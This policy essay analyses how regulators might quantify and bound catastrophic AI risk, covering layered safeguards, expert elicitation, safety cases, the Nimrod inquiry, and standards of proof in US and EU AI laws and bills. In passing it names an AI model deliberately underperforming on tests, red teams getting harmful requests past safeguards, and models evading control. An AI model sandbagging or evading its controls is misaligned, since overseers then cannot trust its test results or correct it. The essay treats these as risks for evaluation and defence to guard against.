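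Testing several layers separately would take fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose identity checks let through 1 attacker in 5, filters fail against 1 in 20 of those, and monitoring misses 1 in 10 of those who get past the filters. All three layers then fail against 1 attacker in 1,000, and testers could check the three rates with about 100 failure-free trials in total. They would have to test the later layers against especially capable attackers, because those attackers are the most likely to get past the earlier layers.

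Theft would bypass all three layers. If someone stole and published the model, and the same 100 groups used it without safeguards, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10. The chance of such a theft would have to stay below 1 in 1,000 a year, even if the developer reserved the whole allowance for theft.

### Where the estimates come from

Police records and past attacks give some idea of how many groups attempt attacks, but the records miss undetected attempts, and AI could encourage people who would not have tried before. Even if nobody had tried in 20 years, the true rate could still be about 0.15 attempts a year, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule.

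Developers can estimate how often safeguards fail by hiring red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Laboratory trials can help measure how much a model improves an attacker's chances, although the results of the trial with 153 novices were consistent with a wide range of possible effects. Developers have to ask experts to fill the remaining gaps.

Structured expert judgement is a more careful way of making these estimates than holding a meeting. The organisers define each quantity precisely, and every expert privately gives a best estimate and a range. In a Delphi study, the experts then see one another's reasoning, usually without names, and may revise their answers. Some organisers also include questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. As a precaution, a regulator could have different people estimate each factor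 without telling them what total would pass.

SaferAI used several of these methods in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, published in late 2025. Its researchers broke each attack into steps and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models simulating experts, linked these factors to AI models' scores on hacking tests. The researchers then drew random values from the estimated ranges thousands of times to see how the uncertainties combined. This method bases the risk estimate partly on measurable test scores, but the link between those scores and real attacks is still a matter of judgement.

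In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records about biological risks. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%.

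Subtracting one median from another gives a rough estimate that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points without those measures and 0.1 points with them. Even the smaller increase is ten times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000, which was for a much less deadly event. If the experts are roughly right, a regulator who adopted that limit would have to require far better protection than the survey considered, or refuse to approve models with this ability.

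The experts may well be wrong. Most of them expected AI to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030, but further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

### How disagreement changes the answer

Suppose one expert puts a model's yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000. The geometric average, which treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equal errors, is 1 in 10,000, so the model just passes. A regulator should therefore choose the averaging method before seeing the estimates. The ordinary average is usually the better choice for a catastrophe, because it gives proper weight to the possibility that the more worried expert is right.

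Uncertainty about each step also increases uncertainty about the total. In the illustrative chain, suppose each of the three factors has a 90% range from a tenth of its best estimate to ten times that estimate. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from 1/54 of its best estimate to 54 times that estimate. If the best estimate equals the limit, the regulator could be only 50% confident that the model meets it. For 95% confidence, the best estimate would have to be 1/54 of the limit, so the safeguards would have to fail only about 1 time in 54,000.

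This calculation is one way to choose the safety margin that the European Code does not specify. It also shows that better evidence would allow a smaller margin. If researchers could measure one of the three factors exactly, the necessary margin would fall from 54 to about 26.

### Who shares the limit

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year means little until the regulator says whether it applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If each of 50 models just meets that limit for loss of control, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes control is about 1 in 200 a year. To keep the industry's total risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, each model's risk could be only 1 in 500,000.

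Misuse works differently because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose that the same 100 groups have 50 equally capable models to choose from, and that every model but the one in the last row has safeguards that fail 1 time in 1,000:

| What the attackers do | Yearly risk from all models |
|---|---|
| Each group tries one model | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each group tries all 50, and the safeguards fail independently | About 1 in 200 |
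| All groups use one careless developer's model, whose safeguards fail half the time | 1 in 20 |

In the last case, the precautions of 49 careful developers barely reduce the overall risk of misuse. Setting a minimum standard of safeguards for every model with the dangerous ability is therefore more useful than dividing an allowance for misuse among developers. The regulator would need to tighten that standard as the number of models grew, since attackers would have more chances to find a failure.

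Dividing a fixed total risk makes more sense for loss of control, but any division would cause disputes. Equal shares for each model would reward a company for releasing many slightly different models. Shares for each developer would avoid this, but companies could then set up subsidiaries, and the regulator would have to reserve some shares for newcomers. Governments could sell the shares, as some do with permits to pollute, though a wealthy company could then buy the right to impose more risk on everyone else. Whatever the method, retiring an old model should free up its share only if nobody can still run a copy.

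### Does a precise limit hide ignorance?

Critics can fairly say that a figure like 1 in 10,000 looks scientific but rests on guesses. In February 2025, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute discussed the problem with experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries, as the OECD describes in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*. Participants noted that advanced AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few incidents from which to calculate a probability. Some also worried that numbers can conceal value judgements. Someone has to decide how many deaths count as severe and how much risk the benefits justify, and those decisions are easy to miss when the limit is stated as a probability.

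Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already set limits implicitly. A developer that releases a model after deciding its safeguards are good enough has accepted some probability of disaster, even if it never calculates it. In the illustrative chain, a developer whose safeguards stopped 19 in 20 attempts would be accepting a 1 in 200 chance of a mass killing every year. It might approve "a 95% success rate" without discussion but hesitate over the 1 in 200 figure. This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that the result is accurate enough to decide whether a model may be released.

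Another reply at the OECD session was that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing limits for it. Its history supports both sides. In 1975 a large American study calculated the probability of reactor accidents by tracing chains of failures. Three years later, reviewers concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small coolant leak and operator errors. The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major contributors to the risk, although many engineers had been more concerned about large pipe breaks.

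A regulator of AI could use estimates in the same way, relying more on comparisons between causes than on the total. In the illustrative chain, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of 50. But if safeguards stop all but 1 attempt in 1,000, a published stolen copy would lead, on average, to 1,000 times as many successful attacks, whether 10 or 10,000 groups are trying. The regulator therefore has good reason to demand strong protection against theft even if it never settles on a total.

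## Safety cases and the chance that the argument is wrong

To turn test results, estimates of how many people might attack and evidence about safeguards into a decision, someone has to argue that together they show a model is safe enough. In several older industries, companies write that argument down in a safety case. The British defence ministry defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition for AI.

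### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The writers divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. For example, failing a hacking test shows that a model can't help hackers only if the test resembles real hacking. Then the writers and their critics look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as the testers not trying hard enough.

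Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety found that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date by the time they took effect. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes the safety case as a response to both problems, because it makes operators assess their own hazards and justify their own precautions. Britain later extended the method to offshore oil and gas, railways and defence.

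Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since helped write several partial examples.

### A safety case about hacking

One of these examples is a template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It uses an inability argument, which means arguing that a model can't do the harmful task even without safeguards. The main line of reasoning runs from the broad claim down to the test:

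1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not significantly help anyone carry out a known type of attack.
3. In particular, it would not let a technical person with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
4. In tests, it does not raise such a person's performance to the apprentice's level on puzzles that involve finding and exploiting software flaws.
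5. The testers brought out the model's full ability, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

The developer would repeat steps 3 to 5 for other attackers, methods and targets, starting with the easiest attacks. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

The test score in step 4 is the easiest part to check. The argument depends mostly on an unstated claim that connects the score to step 3, namely that a model that fails the puzzles would also be of little use in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence for this claim: expert judgments of how closely the puzzles match the stages of an attack, and experiments that measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the puzzles without AI. But volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than criminals. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose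 puzzles the model does badly on, so the template recommends that outsiders check the choice.

Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new types of attack the template instead has the developer promise to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim that the model poses "no risk of novel cyberattacks". They are right, because even a good monitoring system can only show that the developer would notice an attack, not that none will happen.

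An inability argument stops working once a model has the ability, and by 2026 Mythos was good enough at finding software flaws to worry the White House. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how it might do this for misuse by novices with less than $30,000 to spend. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many novices would give up before then, and converts the result into a level of risk. It repeats the estimate after release, and tightens the safeguards if the risk is on course to pass the limit within a month.

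The claim that most needs checking here is that the red team's members are, on average, at least as skilled and motivated as the novices they stand in for. If real attackers are better at getting around the safeguards, the risk estimate will be too low, even if the developer does everything else carefully.

### A small risk inside an argument that may be wrong

Suppose a safety case concludes that a model has a 1 in a million chance per year of helping to cause a mass killing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

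P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Say there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the yearly risk would then be 10%. That was the risk in the earlier illustration if 100 groups used a stolen model without safeguards. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.005

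or about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the figure in the safety case. As with the injector that might have a hidden flaw, almost all of the risk comes from the 5% of doubt. Here the flaw would be in the reasoning, though, and a safety case can't fully account for the chance that it is itself mistaken.

To bring the overall risk down to 1 in 10,000, the chance that the argument is unsound would have to fall to about 0.1%. The regulator would therefore need to be about 99.9% sure of the argument. It could accept less confidence if the consequences of a mistake were smaller:

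| Confidence in the argument | Overall risk if an unsound argument means a 10% risk | If it means a 1% risk | If it means a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

Requiring 99.9% confidence may be unrealistic. It would mean trusting a safety case at least as much as a typical scientific paper, even though the science of testing AI is young and the developer wants the model approved. Ord and colleagues looked at how often careful people make serious mistakes. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

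Physicists have made mistakes of this kind even when the Earth's survival was at stake. Before an American particle collider opened, they calculated that its chance of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The corrected argument gave a lower risk, so a flaw doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

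Doubts about an argument could lower a risk estimate near 50% as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in a million has hardly any room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues also admit that their own reasoning could be wrong. They calculate that even if there were a 90% chance of that, a reader who would otherwise have raised an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million should still raise it to about 1 in 10 million.

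### Adding a second argument

A developer can raise confidence by supporting the same claim with two separate arguments. If each argument has an independent 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. In the example above, the overall risk falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 4,000. A third independent argument would reduce it to about 1 in 74,000, well below the target of 1 in 10,000.

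Shared assumptions remove most of this gain. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each argument's 5% doubt come from one assumption that both rely on. The chance that both are unsound is then about 2.1%, and the overall risk is still about 1 in 480. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption cannot bring the doubt below 2%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much a second argument adds to confidence in software. The first argument was that the program had run through its tests without failing, and the second was a logical proof that it matched its specification. A wrong specification can weaken both arguments, because the proof is then of little use and the testers may also be checking for the wrong results. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third, a useful reduction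 but far smaller than multiplying two small doubts would suggest.

They also found cases in which a second argument that entirely supported the claim left an observer less confident than before, though they don't say whether this happens with real experts. This could happen if a new AI model failed every hacking puzzle, including some that its predecessor had solved, because a sensible reviewer might start to suspect that the test was faulty.

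Puzzles, laboratory trials and expert assessments can all depend on the assumption that people have found out how to get an AI model to perform at its best, even though they look like three separate arguments that the model is not dangerous. A regulator should ask for a list of the assumptions that such arguments share and concentrate its checks on those.

### Scoring the argument

Some engineers try to calculate the confidence that a safety case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to a small part of the hacking template. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to spot the attack through monitoring, five more to revise the safety case, and another to switch off the model.

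This part of the argument has seven components, including the assumptions that connect these claims to the evidence. If the components are independent and all have to be true, confidence in the whole is the product of their probabilities. For 95% confidence, each component needs a probability of about 99.3%. For the 99.9% from the earlier calculation, each needs about 99.986%. The complete safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach even 99.3% for claims about what people will do in a future emergency.

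Every extra step lowers the score, so this method can make a developer that spells out its assumptions look worse than one that hides them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), who work on Assurance 2.0, argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, reviewed twelve scoring methods and found little evidence that any gave trustworthy results. Most of the methods' inventors had shown only that their method produced a sensible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway got implausible answers from nine of the twelve, in some cases by making only small changes to the inventor's own example.

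A regulator should therefore not approve a model just because its safety case scores 95%. The scores are more useful for finding the weakest component, where better evidence from the developer would help most.

### Finding the flaws

Outside critics can find mistakes that the writers miss. Barrett and colleagues mention a review of a missile defence system in which outsiders discovered that the system might launch by accident. One person involved thought the outsiders found the problem partly because they hadn't set out to confirm that the system was safe. Ord and colleagues recommend a formal contest between two teams, in which one assesses the risk as objectively as it can, the other tries to show that the danger is real, and they repeatedly criticise each other's work.

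Assurance 2.0 treats a claim as unsupported until someone has investigated every doubt that critics have raised about it. Every claim above it, including the top one, also counts as unsupported until then. This would stop a developer from outweighing a serious objection with a lot of evidence on other points.

A clean review justifies more confidence when the reviewers are better at catching flaws. Suppose 5% of safety cases are unsound, and reviewers catch 80% of the unsound ones without rejecting any sound ones. After a clean review, the chance that a case is unsound falls to about 1%. Reviewers would have to catch about 98% of unsound cases to bring that chance down to 0.1%. Three teams that each caught 80% would reduce it even further, but only if they tended to miss different flaws.

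A regulator could measure the catch rate by planting known flaws in practice cases. It could also check whether its reviewers are calibrated, meaning that the claims they call 95% certain are true about 95% of the time. By the zero-failure rule, a reviewer would need 59 correct judgements in a row to support a claim of 95% accuracy, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. No regulator will see that many AI safety cases for years, and an unsound one may never cause an accident that reveals the mistake. The regulator therefore has no record against which to check a reviewer's claim to be 99.9% sure about an AI model.

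### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case that missed this danger, though it took almost four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to official inquiry passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

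Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which reported in 2009. He described what had gone wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The ministry had left the whole job of preparing the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who used the Nimrod took no part, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks still needed proper attention, including the fatal one.

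The inquiry's main explanation, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. If the writers would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous aircraft, their conclusion was no evidence that this one was safe. The safety case may even have done harm, because Haddon-Cave found that such documents gave people a false sense of security.

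Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. The armed services and their regulator would write them, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and would keep them up to date throughout the aircraft's life.

The ministry adopted part of this. It set up a new air safety regulator, the MAA, in April 2010. By 2012 the MAA had issued rules for a safety case for each type of aircraft, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. Haddon-Cave had wanted the MAA to own the safety cases, but it only audited them, and its rules still called them safety cases.

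### Are safety cases worth keeping?

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, as an aid to thinking. Feakins and colleagues also defend the method, but they think many AI safety cases risk repeating the Nimrod mistake. In their view, AI researchers mostly write a safety case after a model is finished, to explain why tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the evidence. For AI, a safety case should likewise begin before training and influence choices such as which data to use.

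Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because safety cases have bad effects on how people think. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

That is a good description of what a safety case should be, but it doesn't show how often companies would produce one. If defenders say that any safety case that failed was not a proper one, no accident could count as evidence against the method. The pressures behind the Nimrod case also exist in AI. A developer knows its model better than anyone else, as the Nimrod's crews knew their aircraft, but it also has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the model is safe.

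A regulator can use the developer's knowledge without relying on its conclusion. It could let the developer write the safety case, then pay outsiders to look for flaws in it and publish their unresolved objections alongside it. The regulator could also require the developer to state, before testing begins, which results would make it withdraw its top claim. If the developer can't name any, the regulator should give the safety case very little weight.

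## The standard of proof in AI laws and bills

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. If a safety case leaves a regulator unsure, the regulator must block the release when the law requires the developer to prove safety, but must allow it when the law requires the government to prove danger.

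### What the legal standards mean as probabilities

American law uses several phrases for how strong evidence must be. Three of them form a rough order, and the fourth has no fixed place in it:

| Standard | Usual meaning | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial evidence | A reasonable person could accept the conclusion | No figure, and possibly below 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Just over 50% |
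| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Perhaps 60% to 75% |
| Reasonable assurance | Experts judge the protection adequate | No figure |

"Substantial evidence" is usually the test a court applies when it reviews an agency's decision. The court can uphold the agency even if the judges would have decided the other way. The phrase sets a higher standard in drug law only because Congress defined it there to require well-controlled trials. An AI bill that used the phrase without a similar definition would set the lower standard.

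Regulators apply a "reasonable assurance" standard to medical devices and nuclear plants. In a 2009 decision about the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to equate that standard with 95% confidence or any other percentage.

Courts rarely put numbers on standards of proof, except for preponderance of the evidence. In 1978 the federal judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues in New York what probability they attached to "clear and convincing". Most answers fell between 60% and 75%, and one judge called the standard elusive and unhelpful.

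In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The expected-loss rule rests on the same idea. If "clear and convincing" means 75%, a law that requires such evidence before the government can block a model treats a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong approval, a ratio few people would choose for a model that might help start an epidemic.

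Taking 75% as the figure, each combination of burden and standard implies a value for c, the confidence in safety that a model needs for release:

| Who must prove what | Confidence in safety needed for release |
|---|---|
| Developer must show safety by clear and convincing evidence | 75% |
| Developer must show safety by a preponderance | Just over 50% |
| Government must show danger by a preponderance | 50% |
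| Government must show danger by clear and convincing evidence | Just over 25% |

The two middle rows are almost identical. Under a preponderance standard, who has the burden of proof hardly matters when both sides have plenty of evidence, but it matters a great deal when evidence is missing. If nobody has tested whether a model can help make a pathogen, a developer required to show safety would fail, and so would a government required to show danger. The developer also has the model and the test results, so putting the burden on the government means the side with less information must prove its case.

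A regulator doesn't have to wait until a catastrophe is more likely than not, because the standard of proof applies to a claim, and that claim can be about a small risk. For example, a government could prove by a preponderance of the evidence that a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No American federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The executive order of 2 June left testing voluntary, so a developer can decline the review and still release its model. For the same reason, the order sets no burden or standard of proof.

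Ten days later the government still used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

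The United States had no approval threshold for AI models, but it had a way to stop a model without publishing a threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

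The definition does not quantify "material." It also excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. At least for information, then, the baseline for marginal risk is what people can get without AI models, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's provides the same information.

Under SB 53, this definition determines what large developers must assess, publish and report, but the law does not forbid them to release a model that carries such a risk. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

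The European Union doesn't require prior approval either, and its voluntary Code lets developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act does set a standard of proof for later action. The Commission can ask a developer for further safeguards if the Commission's own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission has the burden of proof, but it can presumably meet this standard even when it thinks the danger is less likely than not.

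### Anthropic's June framework and October draft

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested four grounds on which an agency could act against a developer:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards.

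This is a sensible way to split the burden of proof. On the first three grounds, the agency only has to show that the evidence is missing or poor, so a developer can't benefit from failing to test. On the fourth, someone must have found a danger, so doubt that remains after a proper evaluation favours the developer. Anthropic suggests, as one option for preventing abuse, barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

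The remedies are limited because, as worded, the agency's clearest powers begin after a dangerous model has been released. The agency could fine the developer and stop it from deploying "further" models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft required a risk to be "foreseeable and imminent" before a model could be blocked. In the June proposals, imminence had been a reason to let the agency act before a court ruled.

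The draft took its severity limits from California law. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, D.C., which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

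### The other proposals

Critics compared the October draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July. An order under the bill also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary of Commerce decides whether that risk exists and needs only to make a written finding, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

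The bill also includes a slower check, in which licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. That would move part of the burden of proof to the developer, though reasonable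 steps are easier to prove than safety. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders' Ban Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who ignored the rules. Under such a ban, a developer seeking a permit would bear the whole burden of proof, because development would be prohibited without one.

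*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of development. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and regulators would not first have to find the model dangerous. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which describes a tolerated level of risk without giving a number.

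| Law or proposal | Trigger for action | Severity | Probability | Who proves | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Size of model and developer | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer reports its own assessment | Developer |
| Anthropic, June | Poor evidence, or a finding of danger | In line with SB 53 | "Significant" | Agency shows a listed violation | Agency, or a court |
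| Anthropic, October | Commerce petition | Same as SB 53 | "Foreseeable and imminent" | Commerce | Court |
| FRONTIER Act | Written finding by Commerce | Catastrophic | "Imminent" | Commerce | Commerce, with court review |
| Senate talks | Government judges a model unsafe | Catastrophic | Not settled | Possibly shared | Government, with court review |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Presumed | Presumed | Developer seeking a permit | Government |
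| Amodei, November | A much stronger model, for the speed limit | None needed for the wait | None needed for the wait | Developer assesses, outsiders test | Government, for pacing |

Some proposals also need a rule for what happens if government testing isn't finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require government testing before release but let developers go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Under that rule, a model could be released without passing a test because the government had too few staff. American drug law has a similar default for human trials, which may begin 30 days after a company applies unless the FDA objects, but it has no such default for selling the drug.

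### A yearly chance between 0.1% and 5%

Suppose evaluators have tested a new model properly but can only narrow its chance of causing a catastrophe within a year to between 0.1% and 5%. Suppose also that they spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the risk is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 0.5% and 5%. There is then a 59% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 41% chance that it is below 0.5%.

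If the law stated a tolerated risk, the verdict would follow:

| Burden and standard | Limit of 0.01% a year | Limit of 0.5% a year | Limit of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, clear and convincing (75%) | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Developer, preponderance | Stop | Stop | Release |
| Government, preponderance | Stop | Stop | Release |
| Government, clear and convincing (75%) | Stop | Release | Release |

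With a limit of 0.01%, the burden of proof makes no difference, because even the most optimistic estimate is ten times the limit. With a limit of 0.5% or 1%, the choice of burden and standard of proof can change the result.

But the American laws and proposals in the grid describe the probability in words, if they mention it at all, so what would happen to this model depends on how someone reads them. The June executive order and SB 53 would not stop the model's release. A lawyer could easily call a risk of up to 5% "foreseeable and material", but SB 53 would then require the developer to publish its assessment, not to hold the model back. In Europe, the developer could release the model if its own criteria allowed the risk, and the Commission could intervene afterwards.

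Anthropic's October draft would probably allow the model too. Even a 5% chance per year is only about 1 in 1,000 in any given week, and a court would find it hard to call that imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a determined Commerce Secretary could call it imminent and suspend the model, at least until a court disagreed. Another secretary could see the same range and do nothing.

The June framework gives the agency a better case. An evaluator could reasonably call a 5% chance of catastrophe "significant", and the catastrophe wouldn't have to be imminent. An evaluator who believed the 0.1% figure might disagree, and the agency might have to wait until the model's release to act. The Senate plan would probably allow a block, since the government would decide what counts as unsafe, but the negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

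The Ban Superintelligence Act would stop the model only if it counted as superintelligent. Amodei's speed limit might delay the model's use in building a successor, but a 90-day wait does not reduce a 5% risk unless someone uses the time to find and fix the problem. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block risky training, which could stop a model like this one earlier if officials recognized the danger in time.

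The example also shows a problem with using a single severity limit. The average of the evaluators' range is about 1.25%. At that probability, the expected loss is about 0.6 deaths a year for a catastrophe that kills 51 people, which many useful products exceed, and 12,500 deaths a year for one that kills a million. A law with a single severity limit applies the same word, such as "significant" or "imminent", to both. Aircraft regulators lower the permitted probability as the harm gets worse, and an AI law could do the same by setting a separate limit for each of a few classes of catastrophe.

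### Could officials use the power to punish a company?

The case for placing a high burden of proof on the government is that officials may abuse a power to block models. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse. The Department of Defense had designated the company a supply chain risk, and on 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The export-control order came less than three months after the injunction.

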